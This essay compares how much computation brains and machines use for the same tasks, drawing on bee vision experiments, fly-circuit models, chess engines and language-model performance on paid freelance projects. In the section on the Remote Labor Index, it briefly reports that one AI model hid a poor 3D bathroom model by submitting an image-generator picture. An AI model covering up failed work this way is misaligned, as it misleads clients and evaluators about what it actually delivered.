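The choice of visual task also matters. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and locates several objects in one image, uses about 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Putting it in the middle row and changing nothing else would raise the whole-brain figure above 1e17. But a program that locates objects presumably does more of the visual cortex's work than one that only names them, so the assumed share of that work should rise too, and nobody knows by how much.

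The similarity between classifiers and the cortex has since become weaker evidence. Carlsmith had already noticed that the correlation between a network's accuracy and its ability to predict neurons' responses weakened among the most accurate networks. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) argues that vision science should stop borrowing its networks from AI and develop ones suited to biological vision. Carlsmith needed the similarity to justify matching a classifier to a particular share of the cortex, although a forecast only needs a machine that sees as well as a brain.

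He takes the estimate as weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s isn't much too low. He finds it at least interesting that, to get a whole-brain figure well above 1e17, you would have to suppose that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the FLOP needed to do the work of 1% of V1.

### A bigger classifier and the whole of V1

A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, repeats the exercise with CoAtNet-7, one of the most accurate classifiers of its day. CoAtNet-7 needs 2.6e12 FLOP per image, or 2.6e13 FLOP/s at ten images per second. The post treats this as equivalent to the compute of the whole of V1, which has about 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Scaling up by the ratio of neurons, about 307, gives 8e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

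This figure is inside Carlsmith's middle range and close to Cotra's F of 1e16, but the agreement means little. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as many FLOP per image as EfficientNet-B2, because it was built to be accurate and EfficientNet-B2 was built to use little compute. The post also treats CoAtNet-7 as doing the work of all of V1, whereas Carlsmith treated his classifier as doing the work of a small part of the visual cortex and then corrected for its weaknesses. These choices happen to offset each other. Replacing CoAtNet-7 with EfficientNet-B2, also an image classifier, in the post's calculation would lower the whole-brain figure to about 3e12.

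The post also scales up training compute. CoAtNet-7 took about 2e23 FLOP to train, and 307 times that is about 6e25 FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate for her short-horizon class. Most of the gap arises because multiplying by 307 treats the brain as 307 separately trained classifiers, while in Cotra's formula a larger model also needs more training samples.

The post's author came to distrust the comparison after collecting most of the data, and considered not publishing it. The author had wanted a brain region whose job a program already did, but V1 turned out not to be one. The eye has 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light, while CoAtNet-7 takes in an image of about a quarter of a million pixels. The visual system also has to assemble a scene from the blurred fragments the eye collects as it jumps around, build something like a three-dimensional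 model of it, and track things that move or go out of sight. Some of this may happen outside V1. The author knew of no program that did these jobs nearly as well as people.

*Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) says that human vision is still the standard for many visual tasks, but that machines now beat it on some. People miss things they aren't attending to, such as a gorilla walking through the room, which a computer would catch. The paper also points out that evolution shaped vision for survival, not for finding tumours in CT scans. There's therefore no reason to expect the compute ratio for reading a scan to match the ratio for spotting a predator, so anyone basing an estimate on "vision" has to specify which visual task they mean.

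### Honeybees in a maze

Comparisons with small-brained animals avoid some of these problems. A bee's brain is small, so the scaling from part to whole is less extreme, and biologists have tested bees on tasks like those in machine learning. Shor set out to check the claim in Cotra's report that computer vision models were about as capable as bees on visual tasks while using a similar amount of compute.

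Shor chose few-shot image classification, in which the learner sees one or a few examples of each category before sorting new images. Shor reasoned that a model able to pick up new tasks quickly could learn to do transformative ones. Few-shot classification tests a small part of that ability.

For the bees, Shor relied on an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a three-chamber maze and saw a sample picture at the entrance to the second chamber. From the second chamber it could see four pictures on the back wall of the third, each with a tube beside it. Only the tube next to the matching picture led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes.

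The bees trained for three days, each collecting about 80 rewards for finding the picture that was identical to the sample. The experimenters moved the correct picture around so that the bees couldn't memorise its position, and ran a control to make sure they weren't following the smell of sugar. After training, none of the four pictures was identical to the sample, and the bees had to find the one from the same category. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, where guessing would have given 25%.

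They had also scored about 60% when the pictures were identical, so switching to categories barely lowered their accuracy, although they had never trained on categories. They still received sugar for correct choices during the category test, so they may have learned a little from it. Shor thinks poor eyesight explains why they didn't do better even with identical pictures. The pictures were small and far away, and by Shor's calculation each one would have looked to a bee like an image of 20 by 20 pixels.

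Shor compared the bees with a network by Lee and colleagues (2019), which sorted 32-by-32-pixel images into five categories after seeing one example of each. It was right 72.8% of the time. Because choosing among five options is harder than choosing among four, Shor estimated that the bees' 60% would correspond to about 55% with five. Other networks scored up to about 90% on the same test, but Shor picked the weakest on the list because it was the closest match to the bees.

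### Counting the FLOP

Shor estimated the computation of Lee's network from that of a similar network, ResNet-18, which takes about 5e8 FLOP to process a 112 by 112 pixel image. Lee's network has two thirds as many layers, and its images have about a twelfth as many pixels, which gives roughly 2e7 FLOP per image.

For the bee, Shor applied Carlsmith's mechanistic method to a smaller brain:

- A billion synapses, each carrying 0.3 signals per second at 10 FLOP per signal, come to 3e9 FLOP/s.
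- A million neurons, at 10,000 FLOP/s each for deciding whether to fire, come to 1e10 FLOP/s.
- About a third of the bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which handle much of its visual processing and learning. A third of the total is about 4e9 FLOP/s.
- A bee takes perhaps five seconds to choose, so each choice costs about 2e10 FLOP.

The compute ratio is therefore about 1,000 in the network's favour. Shor had expected the bees to do better.

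Several of these inputs are uncertain. Shor guessed the figure of five seconds from the fact that about ten bees made two visits each in ten minutes. The bees may spend much of that time flying and hesitating. If bees recognise pictures as fast as people do, five pictures (the sample and the four options) would take half a second. The network's total covers only the image it has to classify and leaves out the five examples it also has to process. Shor assigns all of the mushroom bodies to the task, whereas Carlsmith assigned between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex. The table changes these assumptions one at a time and then all together.

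| Assumption | Bee (FLOP) | Network (FLOP) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's central figures | 2e10 | 2e7 | 1,000 |
| The network's five examples count too | 2e10 | 1.2e8 | about 170 |
| The bee needs half a second | 2e9 | 2e7 | 100 |
| 1% of the mushroom bodies do the job | 2e8 | 2e7 | 10 |
| All three changes | 2e7 | 1.2e8 | about 0.2 |

Other corrections would push the ratio back up. Neurons in small animals may fire faster than human neurons, which would raise the bee's total. Engineers can often cut the computation of a network like this one by a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. The bees were also less accurate than the network, so a comparison at equal accuracy would use an even smaller network. Shor considered Carlsmith's shares and thought the bees would be about ten times less efficient even at the low end, though simply multiplying 1,000 by 0.3% gives a ratio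 of 3. The study suggests that the ratio is probably above one, but the size of the advantage is uncertain by more than two orders of magnitude.

The bees worked out how to match categories after three days of matching identical pictures, while the network needed orders of magnitude more practice on few-shot problems. The bees may have needed less practice partly because they are born with relevant knowledge.

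### Shor's dilemma

Shor had trouble choosing a task for reasons that apply to any comparison between a brain and a machine. If evolution selected the animal for the task, the animal may have useful knowledge built in, and nobody can tell how much. Researchers can control what a network has seen, but they can't remove a bee's innate knowledge. If evolution did not select the animal for the task, there's no reason to expect its brain to do the task efficiently. Shor's example is arithmetic, which people do so inefficiently that their performance can't be used to estimate how much compute a transformative model needs.

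Shor considered few-shot classification a reasonable compromise. Bees probably don't have much built-in knowledge of landscapes photographed from a human angle, but they need to tell flowers apart, so their brains shouldn't be extremely inefficient at it. Shor admits that this is debatable, that the theoretical case for the task is not very strong, and that it was chosen mainly because both fields had already studied it.

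Built-in knowledge spoils a comparison of how fast bees and networks learn, but it distorts a comparison of runtime compute much less, because the network also has knowledge from its earlier training. F depends on how much computation each uses once it has that knowledge. For estimating F alone, old skills are therefore safer to compare than Shor's dilemma suggests. Recent skills are still a problem because a high compute ratio on one of them may reflect only the brain's inefficiency, though that ratio would matter for a forecast if transformative AI needs the same skill.

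### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the study but thought that it favoured the machine. A network that does one job should be expected to beat an animal that evolved to do many. He gave three reasons why this would inflate the ratio:

- Bees use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, among other things, while the network only has to extract whatever is useful for sorting pictures.
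- Bees can probably classify a much wider range of images. Shah suspected that the network would fail on stylised pictures, for example, and that bees wouldn't.
- A bee may recognise the right picture and go somewhere else anyway. Bees that could classify with 90% accuracy might still land on the correct tube only 60% of the time.

Another reader recalled that bees were surprisingly narrow and bad at abstract shapes. Shor sided with Shah on this, and the study describes an experiment in which bees sorted abstract figures as symmetrical or not with about 85% accuracy.

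Shah partly accepts that the same argument applies to transformative AI. If specialised networks need little compute, a specialised transformative model should too, and the ratio of 1,000 could still apply. He thinks this depends on whether transformative tasks require a broad understanding of the world, and he guesses that they require a good deal, though less than a person has. In what he called a wild guess, he therefore cut the ratio by a factor of about 50, so that a transformative model would use a twentieth of the brain's compute.

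With Cotra's central brain figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, Shah's ratio gives an F of 5e13 and Shor's gives 1e12. Shor also applied this ratio to Carlsmith's whole range and got 1e10 to 1e14. All of these values are below Cotra's F of 1e16. Shor and Shah moved their forecasts earlier as a result, but by less than their raw ratios would imply.

Shah's correction rests on a judgement about breadth, and nobody has measured how much computation breadth requires. One could add up the FLOP of separate networks for each thing a bee does, from steering to finding its way home, and compare the total with the bee's whole brain. This would avoid having to guess what share of the brain does which job. The total would probably be more than a single well-designed program needs, since separate networks repeat much of the same early processing.

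### Networks that copy the fly

More recent work has compared machine vision with simulated insect brains, and this comparison can be biased in the opposite direction. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested FlyNet, a model of the fruit fly's motion-detecting circuits. FlyNet has 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections, which follow the fly's real wiring. FlyNet and several machine-vision networks watched an object approach, and a small add-on program used their output to predict whether the object would hit or miss.

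FlyNet used 0.186 billion FLOP per run. The competitor that used the most computation, a version of the motion-estimating network RAFT, used 27,402 billion, about 150,000 times as many. Relative to the computation it used, FlyNet also handled noise, flicker, fog and similar disturbances better than RAFT. It failed badly on surface patterns that the researchers had designed to fool it.

The fly's circuit is the specialist in this study, whereas the network was in Shor's. FlyNet receives light from 721 points, while RAFT takes in 416 by 416 pixels, about 240 times as many. RAFT's designers also built it to estimate motion in detail across a whole scene, which is far more than a fly needs to dodge. The factor of 150,000 therefore doesn't compare the compute that flies and machines use for the same job.

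In a more informative control experiment, Garcia-Duran and colleagues took a network with the fly's cell types but without its exact wiring, and removed connections until it had as many as FlyNet. It used slightly less computation than FlyNet and was at least as robust in most of the tests. FlyNet's low computation therefore seems to come from having few connections rather than from the exact wiring that evolved. Evolution may still contribute, because the control kept the fly's general plan of which cell types connect to which. The control also had about 1.5 million adjustable values, compared with FlyNet's 734, which may have helped it.

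*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) reports that a fly-inspired network recognised handwritten digits with 99.34% accuracy. ResNet18, trained from scratch on the same digits, scored 99.22% with 139 times as many parameters. The comparison counts parameters, not FLOP, and digits are easy to recognise, since LeNet scored 98.6% with a smaller network than the fly-inspired one. Results like these suggest that standard vision networks are much larger than some simple tasks require. If so, compute ratios calculated from standard networks are too low for those tasks.

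### Why Cotra multiplied by ten

Cotra's F of 1e16 is ten times her central figure for the brain, so her compute ratio is 0.1. Shor's and Shah's ratios are above one. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of her report, describes two kinds of evidence for her tenfold adjustment.

One was a set of comparisons between things that evolution made and things that people made for the same purpose. The human-made versions typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance. A dialysis machine uses about 1,000 times as much energy as a kidney, and artificial hearts are 10 to 100 times worse than real ones. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. Solar power is about ten times as efficient as its natural counterpart, but takes about 10,000 times as long to pay back the investment.

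Such comparisons are mostly about energy and materials, while F counts operations. The CoAtNet-7 post estimates that V1 runs on 0.18 watts and that the classifier would need 13 watts to handle ten images per second, about 70 times as much. A more efficient chip would shrink that gap without reducing the number of FLOP in the program. Inferring F from kidneys and hearts means assuming that engineers trail evolution in designing algorithms about as much as they do in designing pumps and filters. Shor's result is weak evidence against that assumption, but it concerns algorithms directly.

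For her other evidence, Cotra compared AI systems with animals whose brains use a similar amount of compute. For example, she estimated that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, used about as much runtime compute as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. Alexander replied that he had no idea what this meant, since bees don't play StarCraft. Shor's study improves on this by giving the animal and the machine nearly the same task.

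Cotra called her look at animals cursory and used it mainly to argue that her estimates weren't wildly wrong. She reasoned that if training a transformative model took ten orders of magnitude more compute than she thought, the models of 2020 should have fallen far short of even a fruit fly's abilities. If it took ten orders less, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds. In her formula, changing training compute by ten orders of magnitude corresponds to changing F by between five and six orders. Shor's ratio of 1,000 would lower F by only four orders, from 1e16 to 1e12, so it would still pass Cotra's test.

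## Arithmetic and chess: tasks that need far less computation than the brain spends

A computer adds two six-digit numbers with one FLOP, while a person takes at least a couple of seconds. At Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain could do 2e15 FLOP in two seconds, which is more than 1e15 times what the computer uses. Nobody knows how much of the brain works on the sum, but even if only a millionth of it does, the ratio is still above a billion. Moravec estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, though he rated the brain at 1e14 instructions per second.

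Almost nobody thinks this ratio should set a forecast. Dividing the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s by it gives an F of less than 1 FLOP/s, which the earliest electronic computers already exceeded with a few thousand calculations per second. The ratio is so large because addition has a short, exact procedure that engineers can build into a chip, while the brain has no circuit for it. These facts have no bearing on how much computation it takes to run a company or design an experiment. Computers have also done arithmetic efficiently for decades without making the economy grow ten times faster.

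Chess is a more serious candidate than arithmetic, because playing it well takes planning and judgement, and Moravec used it as evidence for his estimate of the brain's computing power. But it fails both of Erdil's conditions, since it is a recent invention and skill at it never did much for anyone's survival.

### Deep Blue and the factor of thirty

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Like most chess programs, it looked ahead. It tried its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those and so on, then scored the positions it reached and assumed that each side would choose whatever was best for itself. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, describes the 480 special-purpose chips that did most of this work:

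- Together they examined about 200 million positions per second.
- An ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process one position as the chips did, so the whole machine was worth about 8e12 instructions per second.
- At three minutes per move, it examined close to 40 billion positions before each move, which comes to about 1.4e15 instructions.

Other figures for the same machine are lower. Moravec rated it at 3e12 instructions per second, and IBM's web page *Deep Blue* gives 1.1e10 FLOP/s, about 700 times less than Hsu's figure. IBM's figure presumably leaves out the chess chips, whose circuits handled chess positions directly and did no floating-point arithmetic. Hsu's figure is better for comparison with the brain, because the general-purpose processors handled less than 1% of the positions. Hsu's figure gives a compute ratio of about 125, or from 1 to 12,000 across Carlsmith's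 range for the brain.

By Moravec's estimates, Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the brain's computing power when it played nearly level with Kasparov. He had scaled up his brain estimate, 1e14, from the retina. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported the brain estimate. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his 1998 book, he adds that hardly anyone else could reach that efficiency.

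This is very weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had won with a hundredth of its computing power, an efficiency of one in 3,000 would have sounded just as plausible for a game people didn't evolve to play. If a machine had needed far more than 1e14, that would have been hard to reconcile with Moravec's estimate, but he could have said the program was inefficient.

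The match is also only a rough measure of the machine's strength. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that Deep Blue could have won without being the stronger player overall, and gives 2006 as the year when the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating.

### Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer

Later chess programs have needed far less computation. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how slow a computer could be before Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, dropped to Kasparov's Elo rating of 2850. He had Stockfish play thousands of games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. A player rated 200 higher on the Elo scale scores about three quarters of the available points.

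The answer was 68 MIPS, slightly less than the 70 MIPS of a 486 desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. At three minutes per move, that is 1.2e10 instructions per move, about 100,000 times fewer than Deep Blue used. With this figure, the compute ratio is about 15 million. 68 MIPS is also only about half a percent of the FLOP/s that Shor's method gives for a honeybee's whole brain, which fits Christiano's remark that chess needs less computation than an insect brain provides.

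The 68 MIPS estimate is rough. Hippke puts his error on compute at under 50%, but his own figures differ by more than that. In one place Stockfish falls below 3000 Elo at a few thousand MIPS, and in another it holds that level on half the compute of a 200 MHz Pentium, which could do a few hundred MIPS at most. Testing programs against related ones also exaggerates the rating gaps between them. In his follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke notes that Stockfish 13 leads Stockfish 3 by 631 points in the developers' own tests but by only 379 in a list that covers many programs. If this effect made him underrate his slowed-down copies, 68 MIPS is too high. A tenfold error in either direction would still leave the compute ratio above a million.

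Deep Blue exaggerates how far the computation needed for strong chess has fallen, because its designers were not trying to minimise computation. Hsu writes that he spent little time optimising the chips' speed, since it was already adequate, and that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster. According to slides about the chip from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, a machine with just one of the 480 chips would be a strong grandmaster. Programs on ordinary PCs were not far behind. Hsu mentions a match in which one beat Viswanathan Anand, then the second-ranked player in the world, by 4.5 to 1.5 in fast games and lost to him by 1.5 to 0.5 at the slower tournament pace. Hippke estimates that better software has cut the computation needed by at most two to three orders of magnitude relative to the best PC programs of the time.

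The computation needed to play chess at a given level kept falling after that. Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needs about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play fast games equally well. The computation needed therefore halved about every 19 months.

A much larger reduction in computation came from alpha-beta pruning, developed decades before Deep Blue. Once a program finds that one reply to a move wins its queen, it can reject the move without examining the other replies. This lets it look about twice as far ahead with the same computation. Hsu writes that at Deep Blue's depth, pruning makes the search up to 40 billion times faster, provided that the program tends to try the best moves first. Without it, Deep Blue would have needed as much as 3e23 instructions per second, and the compute ratio for chess would have been about 3e-9, making the brain look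 hundreds of millions of times more efficient than the machine.

### Networks that play without looking ahead

A neural network can also pick a move without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and had it play the move with the best estimate. It reached a rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built a network that represents each square of the board separately, processes the position once and outputs a move. It was slightly stronger than the earlier network when the two met in a tournament.

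Monroe and colleagues put the computation at 427 billion operations per move for the 2024 network and 7.6 billion for their own. The first number equals one operation per parameter for each of 79 input symbols, repeated for each of 20 legal moves. Each operation is a multiplication and an addition, so both numbers need doubling to give FLOP. The brain figure in the table is based on 7.5 seconds per move in blitz, or five minutes spread over 40 moves.

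| Program | Level of play | Operations per move | Brain's FLOP per move | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Beat Kasparov at tournament pace | 1.4e15 | 1.8e17 | about 125 |
| Stockfish 8 (2016), slowed down | 2850 at tournament pace | 1.2e10 | 1.8e17 | about 15 million |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network (2024) | 2895 in online blitz | 8.5e11 | 7.5e15 | about 9,000 |
| Chessformer (2026) | Slightly stronger than the 2024 network | 1.5e10 | 7.5e15 | about 500,000 |

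The blitz rows describe an easier task than the other two. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online blitz ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested the networks at slow tournament time controls. The 2024 network's rating drops from 2895 to 2299 when its opponents are other programs.

Matching the level of play exactly matters a great deal, because strength rises slowly with computation. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) found that steady improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields took exponentially more computing power. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) scored 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. At that level, misjudging a player's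 strength by 137 points would change the compute ratio by a factor of ten.

Another reason that networks playing without search need little runtime compute is that other programs did the searching earlier. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on 15 billion estimates by Stockfish 16, which would have taken one processor about 8,900 days to produce. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, worries that knowledge prepared on large computers makes new chess software look better than it is. The objection is sound for his purpose, which was to measure how much human programmers had improved the software. It matters less for an estimate of F, because the compute used to prepare a model counts as training compute. But a model with a high compute ratio at runtime can still have needed a great deal of compute to train.

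### What an early compute ratio measures

Using chess to estimate F would have given about 8e12 FLOP/s in 1997 and about 7e7 in 2020. In Cotra's formula, that difference of five orders of magnitude in F changes training compute by about nine orders of magnitude. Human brains did not change in that time, so the whole difference comes from the software. The first machine to match people at a task therefore sets only an upper limit on the computation required, and programmers may later lower it by orders of magnitude. An early ratio near one, like those for vision, may only mean that the programs are still inefficient.

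For forecasting the date of a first success, the ratio at an earlier first success is a closer comparison than the latest ratio. For chess, the ratio at the first success was about 125. A 486 computer in 1994 was fast enough to play at Kasparov's level with Stockfish 8, but that software didn't exist yet. A forecaster who took F from mature chess software and then also applied Cotra's allowance for better algorithms would count some of the same progress twice. The latest ratio is more useful for estimating how little computation an ability eventually needs.

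Even the first-success ratio depends on how much the developer spends on hardware. IBM paid for 480 custom chips. Without them, the first victory over a world champion would probably have come some years later, with better software and much less hardware.

Chess may also be a poor guide to how far the computation needed for other tasks will fall. One reader of Christiano's post objected that chess software improved through a slow accumulation of chess-specific tricks, while on other problems a single idea can save many orders of magnitude of computation, or programmers find no improvement for decades. Another reader gave the example of Go, where KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core without looking ahead. According to this reader, older programs couldn't reach that level even on large computing clusters.

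### Which conditions carry over to economically central tasks

Chess needs so little computation partly because the game is narrow, its rules are exact, and a program can play as many practice games as its owner can afford. The tasks whose automation would do most to speed up growth or research share some of these features but rarely all three.

Because chess has exact rules, a program can compute the position each move leads to and examine billions of continuations without playing any of them. Some valuable work comes close to this, since a computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof or run software to see whether it passes its tests. But a manager deciding whether to enter a new market or a biologist choosing an experiment has no list of legal moves to search.

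A program can practice a task quickly when its attempts can be checked quickly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, trained on 44 million games. A person playing one game an hour nonstop would need about 5,000 years to play that many. A program that writes proofs or code can make attempts on a similar scale, although it has no opponent that improves along with it. When feedback has to come from customers, patients or a laboratory, the wait for it limits how fast a program can practice.

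Training only on the part of a job that a computer can check may also fail to improve performance on the whole job. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a chess network on puzzles alone, it became much better at puzzles but lost about 260 points of playing strength.

Narrowness is the feature of arithmetic and chess that central tasks share least, and probably the one that matters most for F. A chess program deals with 64 squares and six kinds of piece, while a remote worker of the kind Cotra had in mind needs to know about people, money, machines and many other things, often within one assignment.

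Tests by Ruoss and colleagues give some evidence of how much more computation a general model needs. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, scored 1755 against other programs on Lichess, while their own smallest network, with 9 million parameters, scored 2054. Monroe and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters, which implies about 1e12 FLOP per move if it writes a move in three tokens, or pieces of text. The small network uses about 3e10, so the general model used more than 30 times as much computation and still played worse, though its makers hadn't built it for chess. Even so, 1e12 FLOP is several thousand times less than a brain uses in 7.5 seconds, so breadth on the scale of GPT-3.5 removed only part of the machine's advantage in computation.

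Specialised chess programs have kept their lead over humans and language models. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3652, about 800 points above Kasparov's, and reports that language models struggle at chess.

*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from February 2025, argues that more and more problems are starting to look like chess, with machines overtaking people at tasks where people used to be far ahead. That may well be right about performance, but the compute ratio for chess also depends on how small a program can be and still win. There is good reason to expect machines to improve quickly at programming and mathematics, because answers can be checked exactly and practice takes few resources, but these advantages help mainly during training. If the finished model still has to know about much of the world, it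 could continue to need far more runtime compute than a chess program, even after it has overtaken the people who do the work.

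## Language and office work

Much paid work consists of reading, writing and talking. Language is a far newer skill than vision or movement, and Erdil gives this as a reason why companies built fluent chatbots before robots that can work unaided. But he also treats a small spread in ability as a sign of strong selection. Nearly every child learns to talk fluently, so by that test evolution may have shaped human brains for conversation quite thoroughly, despite having had less time. People differ much more in how well they draft a contract or plan a project, and employers pay mostly for skills of that kind.

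If the brain is wasteful at office work, a machine should be able to do the same work with far less than 1e15 FLOP/s. Language models are a better check on this than chess programs, because language tasks require some knowledge of almost every subject. A model's size also gives a rough estimate of how much computation it uses.

### Runtime compute at human speed

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, every parameter that takes part does roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of the network's many blocks. The parameters that process a given token are the active parameters, and the rest use no computation on it. So:

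Runtime compute = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

For example, a model with 40 billion active parameters uses 8e10 FLOP per token, or 8e11 FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second. That rate, about 7.5 words per second, overstates human speed. Cotra puts reading at about four words per second, conversation at 2.5 and good typing at slightly more than one.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, but developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones on average, so the published sizes are a reasonable guide to how large strong models need to be.

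Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) lists 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, and the company's model card for the successor, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives only the total, so the table treats all of that model's parameters as active, which sets an upper limit on the active count.

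| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second | Compute ratio, with the brain at 1e15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4e10 | 8e11 | 1,250 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.2e10 | 6.4e11 | about 1,600 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.04e11 | 2.1e12 | about 480 |
| Mistral Large 4 (upper limit) | 1e12 | 2e13 | 50 |

All of these models are far smaller than the one Cotra expected to be transformative. K3 at human speed uses nearly 5,000 times less compute than her F of 1e16 FLOP/s. She expected a transformative model to have about 3e14 parameters, about 100 times K3's total and about 3,000 times the number K3 uses per token.

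The ratios depend on the brain figure, and across Carlsmith's range K3's ratio runs from about 5 to about 50,000. They also count the whole brain. If only a tenth of it works on language, K3's ratio drops to about 50. For Cotra's forecast the whole brain is the right comparison, because she derived F from it. The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter also leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention adds little computation for a page of text but can add a lot for texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

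A compute ratio also assumes equal performance, and a model that writes at human speed may still write badly.

### How good the work is

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding public test of paid computer work. It contains 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers on Upwork. Each project has a client's brief, the files needed to do the job and the professional's finished work. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours, with a mean of 28.9, and some took over 100. The AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

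In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model. Anthropic's other current model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

Better models account for only part of the rise. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was also giving each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work. The criticism continued until the second agent approved the work or the money ran out. These conditions are fair for the comparison, since a freelancer also has software and time to revise.

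One failed project called for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but its prongs were so crude that a client would have rejected it. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a poor 3D model of a bathroom and masked it by submitting a picture from an image generator. The Center for AI Safety also lists tasks that professionals can do quickly but models could not do, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. Many of these failures involve seeing, hearing or reacting, which are evolutionarily old skills. But visual work isn't uniformly hard for models, since they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

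The index covers a lot of design, video, audio and architecture as well as language work, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted a broader sample than earlier tests, which had concentrated on software, research and writing. They cite another study in which models came close to human level on tasks such as writing, web search and administration. An index limited to text would probably show higher scores.

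It also leaves out much of what office workers do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with people or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An employee also has to remember what the boss wanted last month and notice when a colleague's figures look wrong. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

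At an automation rate of 41.3%, the assumption of equal performance holds for about two fifths of a varied set of paid projects. For those projects, it makes sense to ask how much computation the machine used.

### FLOP per finished task

We can't answer that from the figure of 10 tokens per second, because models use many more tokens on a task than a person's speech or typing would suggest. They write long chains of reasoning before answering, and they check their work and start again. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on average in one set of tests. In 45 minutes at 10 tokens per second, a model would write 27,000 tokens. At $40 per million tokens written, $26.54 pays for about 660,000 tokens, or 25 times as many.

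Models also work in teams. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or more than a thousand. About 480 copies of a model the size of K3, each running at 10 tokens per second, would together use as much computation as one brain.

A fairer comparison is between the FLOP a machine uses for a whole task and the FLOP a person's brain uses in the hours the task takes them, at 1e15 FLOP/s or 3.6e18 FLOP per hour. Erdil notes that many language models can read 50,000 words in about 10 seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. At four words per second, a person needs about three and a half hours to read them, or 1.25e19 FLOP. A model of K3's size needs about 1.4e16 FLOP for the same text (67,000 tokens), excluding attention. The person therefore uses roughly 900 times as much compute as the model, close to the ratio at human speed.

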